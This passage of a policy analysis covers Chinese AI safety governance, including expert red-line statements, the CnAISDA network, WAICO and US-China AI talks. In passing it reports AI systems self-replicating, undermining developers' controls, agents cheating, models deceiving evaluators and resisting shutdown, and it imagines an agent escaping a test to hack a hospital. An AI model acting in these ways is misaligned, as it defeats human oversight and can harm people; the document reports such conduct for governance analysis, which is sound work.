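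At WAIC the laboratories mostly defended releasing open weights. Their leaders told Graylin and colleagues that the government was not pressing them to close their models, and DeepSeek planned to keep publishing its weights. Their reasons were mainly commercial. Chinese customers pay little for text models, so growth has to come from abroad, where free downloads help advertise the models. Openness also helps with the shortage of chips. Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after it launched Kimi K3 because it had run out of computing capacity, according to Scientific American. Publishing the weights lets other companies run the model on their own hardware.

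There is also a political argument for keeping Chinese models open. Xi presented open-source AI as a public good at WAIC, and Chinese models in foreign products bring China influence and goodwill. Closing the best models would undercut Xi's message, particularly in the developing countries that joined WAICO. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* concludes from the releases of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 that officials did not consider any of them an unacceptable risk.

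The case for more caution rests on future developments. Graylin doubts that the agreement on open weights is as durable as the laboratories believe, because the ministry was already discussing restrictions while their leaders reported no pressure. A discussion organised by Tsinghua University's centre for international security (CISS) considered whether open models are global public goods and what new dangers arise when they can act as agents. According to Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*, the government may choose a compromise that treats models differently according to their risk. Most models would stay open, and only the most capable would need special approval. Tse and colleagues propose a similar approach for companies.

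Much of the disagreement is over whether releasing an open model is acceptable because someone else already offers a comparable closed one. Supporters argue that making a capability free adds little danger if it is already on sale. But a company that sells access can ban customers who misuse its model, while nobody can cut off a user who has downloaded the weights. The argument also works only while Chinese models are behind. A joint American and British evaluation put Kimi K3 about six months behind the American frontier, according to Lawfare. But on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, GLM-5.3 led narrowly in August, scoring 84.5 percent against 83.8 for Anthropic's Fable 5 and 83.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol. GLM-5.3 was still far behind at exploiting the flaws it found, but a Chinese developer that applied Moonshot's rule strictly to CyberGym would already have had to withhold the weights.

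## Expert statements and the China AI Safety and Development Association

Since 2023, a small group of Chinese scientists has issued joint statements with foreign colleagues asking governments for limits on AI that stay fixed for everyone. Moonshot's rule for publishing weights, by contrast, loosens whenever a competitor moves ahead. In February 2025, some of these scientists launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which represents China in meetings with foreign AI safety institutes.

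Five people appear repeatedly in the expert statements. Andrew Yao, a dean at Tsinghua University, is China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu, founded Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research. Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs, leads a Tsinghua centre for international security. Xue Lan and Zeng Yi both advise the government on AI.

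### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Yao and Zhang founded the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) with the foreign scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. At the first meeting, near Oxford in October 2023, participants called in general terms for research and policies to prevent unacceptable risks, according to CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). Their later requests were more specific. The names below come from IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* and, for London, from Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

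| Meeting | Main subject | Chinese signatories besides Yao include |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, March 2024 | Things no AI system should do | Zhang, Fu, Xue, Zeng; Zhang Peng, head of Zhipu; Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance |
| Venice, September 2024 | How to enforce such limits | Fu, Xue, Zeng; Tang Jie, chief scientist of Zhipu; Yang Chao and Lu Chaochao of the Shanghai AI Laboratory |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | AI systems that deceive people | Zhang, Fu, Xue; Zhu Yibo, co-founder of StepFun; Wei Kai of CAICT |
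| London, April 2026 | Cyberattacks and biological attacks by criminals and terrorists | Zhang |

**Beijing.** The scientists proposed five red lines in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). No AI system should:

- copy or improve itself, or create an equally capable system, without explicit human approval and assistance;
- "unduly" increase its power and influence;
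- substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction;
- carry out cyberattacks by itself that cause serious financial losses or similar harm;
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross one of the other four lines.

Words such as "unduly" are vague, and even the line on copying is hard to apply. Read literally, it requires both approval and assistance. The Fudan-linked researchers who reported self-replication that December had asked their systems to make the copies but had not assisted them, so the systems crossed the line. But an AI that makes copies without approval is more dangerous.

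The statement asked each government to register models and training runs above a certain level of computing power or capability. Access to global markets would depend on a country's rules meeting a common standard, and an international audit would check whether they did. Developers would have to show convincingly that their systems would not cross the lines. Developers and public funders would spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Zhipu's head and ByteDance's head of research both signed the statement, but CMLKevin and Sun's rough estimate of alignment staff at Chinese companies suggests that those companies spend far less than a third.

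The next day the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials and company heads. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), the organisers' own announcement, reports that the officials "expressed enthusiasm", which did not commit them to anything.

**Venice.** Six months later, the scientists addressed enforcement in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024). They proposed early-warning thresholds, which resemble the Shanghai AI Laboratory's yellow lines. A developer whose model crossed a threshold would have to submit a *safety case*, a quantitative argument that the design is safe, as engineers do for other dangerous technology. Governments could require independent experts to approve the safety case before the developer trained the model further or released it.

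The scientists also wanted countries to agree on incident reports and emergency plans, and to fund research into verifying each other's claims, for example with audits or mechanisms built into AI chips. But they wrote in the same statement that the science needed to control such advanced AI did not exist yet, so their proposal, taken strictly, would have stopped the most advanced models until it was developed.

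The "Shanghai Consensus" states that some AI systems already show both the ability and the tendency to undermine their developers' controls. Earlier statements had placed most of the risks in the future, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on WAIC 2025. The scientists who signed the consensus asked for safety tests before and after release, red lines that an international body could verify, and research into AI that is safe by design. Much of this repeated the Venice statement, but the signatories now based it on evidence from existing models.

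The London statement is the latest and most detailed, and unlike the earlier ones, it focuses on AI-driven attacks. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) gives the text in Chinese and English. The scientists predicted that within a year, criminals or lone individuals with minimal resources would gain some of the cyberattack capabilities that only states used to have. They thought some damage was already likely.

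The scientists' main request was that governments and developers agree on capability thresholds that would trigger testing and, where necessary, a delay before release. A "legal compact" would make this binding. Verified defenders would get early access so that they could repair software first. For biology, the scientists wanted DNA synthesis laboratories to screen every order, and developers of open-weight models to filter dangerous knowledge out of the training data. They also proposed levels of oversight similar to those for biological laboratories, so that developers would not make the most important decisions alone.

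The scientists consider delays particularly important for open-weight models, which puts more pressure on Chinese developers than on most others. Four months later, Z.AI delayed the release of the GLM-5.3 weights by two weeks. This partly fits the scientists' proposal, but the company chose the length itself, and no law required the delay.

Between the Beijing and London statements, the emphasis moved from what AI might do by itself to what people might do with it. The London text mentions loss of control mainly as a warning near the end, and it drops the demand for a third of research budgets. The shift makes agreement between governments easier, because Beijing and Washington both fear terrorists and neither has to admit that its own companies' models are hard to control. Xiao Qian (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, likewise considers misuse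 by such groups the most promising subject for early cooperation. But the shift also means that loss of control, the founders' original concern, gets less attention just as tests are producing more evidence of it.

### Superintelligence and the World Internet Conference

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people at nearly all intellectual work. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and controllably, and the public strongly supported building it. Yao and Zhang were among the signatories.

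This call goes further than the dialogues because it would ban systems above a certain level of ability, whatever they do with it. A developer could respect all five red lines of 2024 and still break the ban. But the call does not specify who would decide when scientists broadly agree. Zeng gave the clearest argument for waiting in an April 2026 panel with US Senator Bernie Sanders. In remarks quoted by MIRI, he said there was no practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough to rule out catastrophe.

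A month after the call, about 40 Chinese and foreign experts published a report at the CAC's World Internet Conference. Zeng led the work with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge. The two head the conference's AI safety programme, whose members include Alibaba, according to the conference's *Leads of AI Safety and Governance Promotion Program* (2025).

The experts criticised the fact that only a few countries take part in joint tests of frontier models. They wanted the United Nations at the centre of a broader system, with three main tasks:

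- **Agreement on the worst risks.** Countries would jointly restrict the use of AI in sensitive work on missiles and on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.
- **Early warning across borders.** Countries would share testing tools and platforms.
- **Emergency response.** If a catastrophic risk appeared, they could suspend dangerous experiments and stop the use of a model.

The last of these resembles Zhou Hui's proposal to let China's cabinet suspend dangerous AI, but it would apply internationally, where it would be much harder to enforce. AI Safety in China says the report emphasizes frontier risks far more than the conference's earlier publications did and could shape the CAC's views, though the official accounts of the main sessions didn't mention these risks.

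Chinese scientists have also helped assess the evidence on AI safety. Zeng sat on the expert panel of the first International AI Safety Report, led by Bengio and published in January 2025. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI was one of its writers. Zhang was a senior adviser and also contributed to the 2026 edition. In July 2026, Yao, Xue, Zhang and Concordia AI's Brian Tse were on the steering committee of the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026*, whose principles include keeping systems interruptible and under human oversight.

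The same few people are involved in nearly all of these projects, so a long list of statements does not show broad support among Chinese scientists. The signatories from companies, CAICT and the Shanghai AI Laboratory are better evidence that the concern has spread.

### Why China chose a network

Britain and the United States announced the first AI safety institutes in November 2023. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes how China took more than a year to follow. At a Beijing conference in June 2024, several Chinese panellists welcomed the idea of a Chinese institute, and Zeng announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" that month. Organisations in Beijing and Shanghai competed to become China's institute, and websites appeared that claimed to represent it.

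CnAISDA ended the competition by including most of the main candidates. It had its debut on 11 February 2025 at an official side event of the AI Action Summit in Paris. Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure* (2026) names eight founding institutions:

| Kind of institution | Founders |
|---|---|
| Universities | Tsinghua, Peking |
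| Research institutes | Shanghai AI Laboratory, Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences |
| Bodies under the MIIT | CAICT, China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID) |

Tsinghua is at the centre of the association, which uses the university's address and telephone number. CCID is the surprising member because it has done little work on AI safety. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may provide organisational help or represent the interests of industrial development.

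Two main reasons have been given for making the association a network: it spares the government from favouring one of several powerful institutions, and it allows China to take part in international discussions without creating a body that might impose tests on Chinese companies. The association describes its task as "representing China in dialogue" with foreign institutions, according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?*. Canada, France and India also built their institutes from existing organisations.

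In mid-2025 CnAISDA seemed to have no staff, research teams or budget of its own, while the British institute had more than 100 full-time employees and £50 million a year. Members such as CAICT and the Shanghai AI Laboratory do test models, but each decides for itself what to test and what to publish. If two members reached opposite conclusions about a model, the association would have no staff to resolve the disagreement.

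The association's English name puts "safety" before "development", but its Chinese name reverses the order. Singer and colleagues think this may be deliberate, to emphasise safety abroad and development at home.

### What the association has produced

CnAISDA organised a plenary session at WAIC in July 2025, the first time one of the conference's main sessions dealt explicitly with AI safety. At the session, Huo Fupeng, who heads a research centre under the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), publicly confirmed that the founders had the government's support. Singer and colleagues had guessed a month earlier that the NDRC might be the association's patron, and Huo's appearance is consistent with that but does not prove it.

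The most concrete result of the session was a new version of the companies' voluntary pledge of December 2024. Five more companies joined, including the phone makers Honor and Vivo, bringing the total to 22. Concordia AI reports that the signatories now also promise to help prevent risks "in frontier fields" and to take part in international exchanges on safety. But the new version does not explain what the frontier risks are, and it no longer mentions agents or robots. CAICT has published 43 common practices for keeping the promises, but they are too general to show what any particular company does.

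On 18 July 2026, the association held a closed meeting on frontier AI and critical infrastructure with more than 70 people. Yao presented Tsinghua's work on automated safety tests and named misuse, loss of control over long tasks, and "cognitive erosion" as dangers. He sounded much more practical than at WAIC in 2024, when he warned that without action "we are going to be eliminated".

At the same meeting, Xu Jia of the Shanghai AI Laboratory presented a model for grading the maturity of AI safety work. TC260's working group on AI safety had made the maturity of companies' safety work a priority that spring, and the group's chair runs Xu's laboratory. The association is therefore discussing work that could become a standard, but the working group would write it.

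In October 2025 AI Frontiers described obstacles to turning the association's ambition into influence. The association has since remained mainly a place for meetings. It has some value as a single point of contact in China for foreign institutes, but its members would probably have done most of the technical work without it.

### Industry leaders and sceptics

Company leaders began to speak more openly about advanced AI in 2026. Xiao says that Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's chief executive, and Tang Jie, co-founder of Z.AI, discussed artificial general intelligence in public and stressed safety evaluation and responsible deployment. She sees a consensus emerging among Chinese developers, similar to the one in the United States.

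Liang also co-authored the paper in which DeepSeek described how its agents cheat and, as Thorbecke notes, called agents' behaviour potentially "untrustworthy". This is stronger evidence of his views than a speech would be, because DeepSeek admits faults in its own systems in the paper. Tang had signed the Venice statement two years earlier, including its demand that independent experts be able to delay a release.

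Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of Huawei, is less worried. He wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to run into the risks that American companies debate. He said Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" before they could feel those risks too, but he also acknowledged the need for balance. Huawei sells AI chips, so it would profit from that acceleration.

Other critics, including Chinese officials who speak of "fearmongering", consider the warnings self-serving and see American calls for a slowdown as an attempt to hold China back. The suspicion is understandable, since a pause would preserve the lead of whoever is ahead. But it doesn't explain why Yao or Zeng would give the same warnings, since the limits they want would also bind Chinese developers.

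Many Chinese experts and officials put other problems first. At WAIC in 2025, the science minister, Yin Hejun, named technological monopolies and the AI gap between rich and poor countries as major challenges. Digital Watch's *China science groups release global AI governance initiative* reports that Liang Zheng, a Tsinghua governance scholar, also pointed to widening gaps between countries. People with these priorities are unlikely to support a ban on more capable systems, though neither Yin nor Liang dismissed the danger of extinction.

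### How far the experts' words have travelled

Singer and colleagues think the people behind CnAISDA may be influencing China's leaders. In April 2025, two months after CnAISDA's launch in Paris, the Politburo, the party's 24 most senior officials, held a study session on AI. According to the official account, the session included a call for systems of technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. Xi repeated these demands in July 2026, and TC260 included them in version 3.0 of the national framework.

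The language predates the dialogues, although the timing suggests a connection. In July 2023, China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, called for "effective risk warning and response mechanisms", as MIRI's collection of quotations shows. Chinese officials also use such phrases for floods and epidemics, so they could have reached the same wording without reading any of the scientists' statements.

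The phrase about keeping AI "always under human control" is easier to trace. An advisory committee of the Ministry of Science and Technology, chaired by Xue, included it in a set of ethical norms published in 2021, and Xi used nearly the same words five years later. If Xue contributed to Xi's wording, he did so through an official post, two years before he and his colleagues began signing international statements on extreme risks.

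The dialogues' language clearly influenced CnAISDA. In Beijing, the scientists wanted governments to be able to stop the "distribution and operation of dangerous models". The initiative the association presented in Paris aims to curb the "proliferation and operation of dangerous models". It also takes up the Venice proposals for scientific consensus on red lines and for early-warning thresholds, although the Chinese version includes only a call for early warnings, with no thresholds.

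The experts' initiative also took wording from the government. It calls for cooperation against the use of AI by terrorists, extremist forces and international organised crime, a list that had appeared in the government's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023. The chair's statement at WAIC 2026 used the list again, so someone who compared only the 2025 and 2026 texts would wrongly credit the experts with it.

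The expert statement that most closely matches a recent official text came from Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University who was not part of the dialogues. Zheng briefed the Politburo at its April 2025 session. In a speech at WAIC that July, he said AI was beginning to improve itself and could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control" once it ran its own training. Fourteen months later, TC260 warned in the preface to version 3.0 that AI's progress might go beyond what people can foresee and control. Many researchers share this worry, so the similarity doesn't prove that the drafters took it from Zheng. But he had direct access to the leadership, which signing an international statement does not provide.

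The red lines can be traced furthest outside the government. They passed from the Beijing statement into the Shanghai AI Laboratory's AI-45° Law, then into the laboratory's risk framework, and from there into DeepSeek's policy of December 2026. Yang Chao and Lu Chaochao, who co-wrote the paper on the AI-45° Law, had signed the Venice statement. The yellow lines are harder to trace because Zhou Bowen proposed them at WAIC in July 2024, two months before the scientists called for early-warning thresholds in Venice. The laboratory may therefore also have influenced the dialogues.

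None of these efforts has led to a rule that binds developers. Chinese regulators do not require companies to register large training runs, submit a safety case, or spend a fixed share of their research budgets on safety. An institution might not adopt the view in a statement its staff sign. Wei Kai, who directs CAICT's AI institute, signed the warning in Shanghai that existing systems already undermine their developers' controls, but four months later CAICT gave loss of control only a medium-low priority.

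## China in the international negotiations

Since 2023 China has pursued international agreements on limits for AI through the United Nations, an organisation it founded and direct talks with the United States. By early December 2026 the talks with the United States had led to an understanding on nuclear weapons, a dialogue and a plan for a channel to report AI incidents, none of which limits what a developer may build.

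### Four demands since 2023

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, and Chinese officials still make its main demands. They say all countries should have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size or political system, and that AI should always remain under human control. They want discussions within the United Nations to lead to an international body for governing AI. They also say no country should disrupt the supply of AI technology through monopolies or "unilateral coercive measures", which mainly means American export controls on advanced chips.

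Most governments could accept the demand for equal rights as a principle, but it affects safety because Chinese diplomats can use it to object to a worldwide limit on the strongest models. Such a limit would preserve the American lead.

Of China's positions in the negotiations, its demand for human control of AI has changed the least. Premier Li Qiang repeated it in July 2025, according to Concordia AI's *World AI Conference Recap*, and Xi Jinping repeated it at three meetings in 2026. The demand is easy to agree with because it doesn't specify what a company must do for its AI to count as under control.

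The Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 makes 13 proposals, including platforms for countries to recognise one another's safety tests, a global system for sharing information about threats, and safety guidelines for open-source communities. It also supports the early launch of a United Nations scientific panel and a regular UN dialogue on AI governance. But Concordia AI points out that the plan was issued in the name of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference, not directly by the central government, and that nobody has publicly taken responsibility for carrying it out.

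In a speech at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July 2026, Xi called for shared rules and technical standards, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). He also promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years, as China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reports. Unlike the training offer, his promise to keep AI "safe, reliable and controllable" had no numerical target or deadline.

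China has found it hardest to be consistent about export controls. Its draft controls of October 2026 are partly meant to prevent misuse, which is also one of the US government's reasons for restricting chips. China has also been reluctant to buy some of the chips it is allowed to have. In May the United States approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to about ten Chinese companies, up to 75,000 each. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) attributes the reluctance to the conditions that the US government take a share of the revenue and that the chips pass through the United States for testing, which raised Chinese fears of tampering. In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, was still complaining about a lack of orders.

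The United States has begun to restrict AI models as well as chips. Asia Society describes a 2026 order that used export rules to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5, because adversaries might jailbreak it. Both governments now see some AI software as too dangerous to share freely. This weakens China's complaint but gives the two sides something to negotiate about.

### WAICO

Li proposed a global AI cooperation organisation at WAIC in 2025 to deepen cooperation on innovation, narrow the gap between rich and poor countries, and coordinate governance. The plan was vague, and even the choice of Shanghai for its headquarters was tentative. Ma Zhaoxu, a vice-minister of foreign affairs, invited other countries to help design the organisation.

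On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia among the members, and China Economic Review adds Brazil, Venezuela, Ethiopia and Cameroon. None of these countries has an AI developer near the frontier. WAICO could help them choose, test and regulate the AI they use, but it can hardly set limits for the strongest models while American companies make most of them.

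Its powers also appear modest. Xinhua says it will be an independent intergovernmental organisation that upholds the purposes of the UN Charter and promotes cooperation, so that AI is "beneficial, safe and fair". Xinhua's report mentions no right to test models, inspect laboratories or give orders. By contrast, the International Atomic Energy Agency, which people often suggest as a model for governing AI, sends inspectors to nuclear sites.

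WAICO has existed for less than five months and has produced little so far. TC260, a Chinese committee, gave it a role in version 3.0 of the national framework, but this is the committee's plan rather than WAICO's own work. The 5,000 training places are likewise a promise by China.

China Economic Review, citing Caixin, describes WAICO as an attempt to shape governance outside the United Nations system. This is hard to reconcile with China's demand for a central UN role, especially since the 2023 initiative called for a governing body to come out of UN discussions. But UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of that initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Either he doesn't see WAICO as a rival to the UN or he prefers not to say so. An organisation in Shanghai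 benefits Beijing because China is by far its strongest member in AI, whereas in the United Nations China has to deal with the United States.

### Talks with the United States, 2024 to 2026

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, following an agreement between Presidents Xi and Biden in San Francisco the year before. The American delegation came from the National Security Council and the State Department, and the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese delegation. The two governments published separate accounts, neither of which contains a commitment on safety. The White House wrote that it had raised the misuse of AI, including by China, while the Chinese side recorded its objection to American restrictions.

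In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments' accounts include this statement. In mid-2026 Asia Society still considered it the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries. It covers the decision to launch but not systems that detect incoming missiles or recommend targets, so an officer with a few minutes to approve a machine's recommendation would still formally be in control.

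After Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, the United States and China never scheduled a second round of talks. Asia Society attributes this mainly to staffing, because diplomats and White House officials had run the talks and no agency with technical expertise could continue them. A lack of interest would explain the pause equally well, since the new administration could have appointed other people.

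During Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to start a government dialogue on AI, according to the Chinese foreign ministry. The ministry named no topics. Washington issued no matching statement at first, so the American account came from interviews. Trump spoke of "possibly working together for guardrails", and Bessent wanted a protocol to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", such as criminals and terrorists. DigiChina's specialist forum, *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, considered the promise of the new channels uncertain. Bessent expected talks within four to eight weeks, according to Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, but they took about four months to start.

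**Washington, September 2026.** The new dialogue first met the weekend before Xi's state visit, as part of the eighth round of trade consultations (Chinese Ministry of Commerce, cited in Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). On 26 September both governments published lists of what they had agreed, which makes this the best-documented step since Lima.

The Chinese and US texts are nearly identical on AI. In item seven of *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs announces a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange "in November 2026", and promises a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), contains the same two points but puts the next exchange "by November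 2026".

The White House also said the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", or SI. This is Trump's new name for all AI, not just systems that far surpass people. He thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. The Chinese ministry's list uses "AI" throughout, so the American account is the only source for the agreement on the name.

Neither text explains the channel. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it isn't clear which incidents would be serious enough to use the channel, or what each side would tell the other. Analysts cited in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) saw no major breakthrough at the summit but thought its working groups could keep disputes from escalating.

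**Shenzhen, November 2026.** Trump and Xi met again on 19 November. The next day Bessent said on television that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that no major military operation should start without a person involved. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he counted this among the trip's main achievements. Such an agreement would go well beyond the one reached in Lima, which covered only nuclear weapons.

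The official Chinese account does not mention the understanding. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, but this is his own remark, not a joint decision. Bessent may still be right, since China's 2025 arms control white paper had called for weapons to stay under human control and Xi therefore had little reason to object. Without a shared text, however, it is unclear what counts as a "major" operation or what a human has to do to be "involved". *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by late November neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

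According to EconoTimes' summary, Trump also used the visit to reject global regulation that could "control or stifle" AI. Neither Xinhua's account nor AsiaOne's report of the interview mentions the exchange on AI that both governments had announced for November. The Korea Times had read the September wording as referring to the presidents' own meeting. If that was correct, the second exchange consisted of a few sentences between the two leaders. They were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

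### A proposal to slow down

In a September 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed pacing the development of frontier AI, with China's cooperation. According to Lim (2026), in *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*, the essay discussed the technology's potential and grave risks but also presented its development as a race between democratic and authoritarian governments. On 14 September, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper good global governance.

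TC260 published version 3.0 of the national framework on the same day, probably by coincidence, since a new version comes out every September. The framework describes models that deceive their evaluators and resist being shut down, which shows that Guo's answer did not express a settled official view that the danger is imaginary. Two of his three complaints, confrontation and vicious competition, concern rivalry between countries.

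**Why Beijing refused.** Anthropic was poorly placed to ask China to slow down. In a report published on 14 May, while Trump was in Beijing, it had argued for keeping advanced chips from China and warned that Chinese laboratories could use loopholes to narrow the American lead to a few months. Fudan University presents the report as a call to slow China's AI development. A Chinese official would see a company that first asked Washington to hold China back and then asked China to slow down voluntarily, although someone who thinks an American lead gives more time for safety can consistently want both chip controls and a slower pace.

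A shared slowdown could also affect the two countries unequally. Suppose American developers are six months ahead, and both sides stop training stronger models for a year. If chip controls stay in place, American companies can keep buying better chips than Chinese companies can, so the gap will probably be wider when training resumes, even if both sides keep the agreement.

Chinese experts also worry about who would write the rules. Bessent said in May that the United States would put "U.S. best practices and U.S. values" into AI models and "roll those out to the world". Cai Cuihong, a Fudan scholar quoted by Concordia AI, wrote the same week that China would not accept being "folded passively" into frameworks the United States alone had defined.

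The Trump administration had its own reasons for not taking this up. Bessent called it "of utmost importance" to stay ahead of China and thought Beijing was willing to talk only because the United States was ahead. If the United States slowed down and China did not, that lead would disappear, and the two governments have no agreed way of checking each other's training runs. Mistrust was also high. In the spring, the White House had accused actors based mainly in China of copying American models on an industrial scale. According to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026), Xi asked for safeguards at the September summit, while Trump resisted curbs.

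Beijing therefore rejected an idea that came from a company and that the American government was not offering. It gave up nothing by refusing, and the refusal is only weak evidence of how China would respond to a real American offer that included limits on both sides and some concession on chips.

Outside observers disagree about China's position. Lim thinks Beijing is ready to address AI risks but wants an equal say in setting international standards. Lee expects Chinese officials to show little interest in slowing AI development on any terms. If Lim is right, Beijing could accept a fairer offer, but Lee would expect it to refuse again.

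Both readings have some support. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, an influential Beijing think tank, argued in May that loss of control could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises, and that only China and the United States could lead the world towards effective governance. The institute clearly wants cooperation. But neither the 2023 initiative nor the September 2026 list offers to slow development, even in return for chips, so Lee's reading fits the documents better on the question of pace.

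The incident channel that followed twelve days later can't settle the disagreement, because it doesn't slow anyone down. A better test would be a measure that requires China to give something up, such as a joint rule delaying the release of open-weight models with strong hacking abilities until defenders have had time to repair their software.

### Where the two sides' documents overlap

Most Chinese experts who wrote about the talks in May asked for less than a slowdown. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University called a sweeping agreement "unrealistic" and recommended focusing on narrow subjects where both countries face the same danger. The table compares support for several of these subjects.

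| Measure | Chinese support | American support | Still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting AI incidents | List of September 2026 | Fact sheet of September 2026 | A definition of an incident |
| Human control over using nuclear weapons | Account of November 2024 | Account of November 2024 | Rules for AI in warning systems and targeting |
| Human involvement in other military decisions | White paper of 2025, in general terms | Bessent's interview | A shared text |
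| Preventing help with CBRN weapons | National framework since 2024 | Government tests of models since 2024 | A way to compare secret results |
| Keeping strong models from criminals and terrorists | Initiative of 2023 | Bessent's interviews | A policy on open weights |
| Shared safety tests | Action Plan of 2025 | Little, as testing becomes more secret | A partner with a mandate |
| Slowing frontier development | None | None | Interest from either government |

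The incident channel has the most support. Xiao warns that one country could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. For example, an American company's agent might escape from a test and break into the computers of a hospital group in Guangzhou. Chinese investigators might then trace the intrusion to American servers and suspect the US government. A call within hours could prevent retaliation if the caller can explain which system is responsible and when it will stop.

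Before that call can happen, the company has to notice the escape and tell its government. Officials then have to decide that the incident is serious enough to report, and accept that doing so tells a rival what the agent can do. If they wait until they are certain, the warning may come too late, but if they report every minor fault, the other side will stop paying attention. The channel is least useful for downloaded models. When a criminal in a third country uses a Chinese open-weight model in an attack, the Chinese government may know no more about it than the victim does.

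Asia Society considers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks perhaps the easiest subject for technical talks, since neither China nor the United States gains if terrorists learn to make such weapons. The United States already has experience in assessing some of these risks. Since April 2024, the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the American nuclear arsenal, and the national laboratories have tested Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks in a top-secret environment. They also helped build filters that detect dangerous requests.

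Secrecy limits what China and the United States can share, because a good test question about a nuclear weapon may itself contain useful information. More realistically, each government could start by testing its own country's models with its own questions, then tell the other which subjects it covered and how many models failed. Each would have to take the other's answers largely on trust. Cyberattacks are even harder to discuss, because Washington accuses China of hacking American infrastructure and talking about defences could help the attacker.

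The Action Plan supports countries recognising one another's tests, but the United States has moved in the opposite direction. An executive order of June 2026 set up a classified test of models' cyber capabilities and encouraged developers to give the government access up to 30 days before release. That month, officials reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, to pause publication of its evaluations. Xiao proposes instead that China and the United States run parallel exercises, each working through the same imagined emergency with its own staff. This would avoid most of the secrecy problem, since neither side would have to show the other a model or a test.

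### Who would sit at the table

Both governments have trouble finding people to carry out an agreement on even one of these measures. On the American side, CAISI knows the most about testing frontier models but cannot decide whether a company may release one. Its position in Washington is also weak. In April 2026 the White House pushed out its new head, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked for Anthropic. Bessent leads the talks because they grew out of the trade negotiations, and the president listens to him, but his staff is small and the Treasury does not usually have a major role in AI. The National Security Agency has the expertise on cyberattacks but is unlikely to join early talks with China because it is an intelligence agency.

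China has no institution that can both compare testing methods with CAISI and make commitments for the government. The Ministry of Commerce announced the first session of the dialogue, and the foreign ministry published the agreement on the incident channel, but neither ministry tests models. The Chinese institutions that do test models cannot commit the state.

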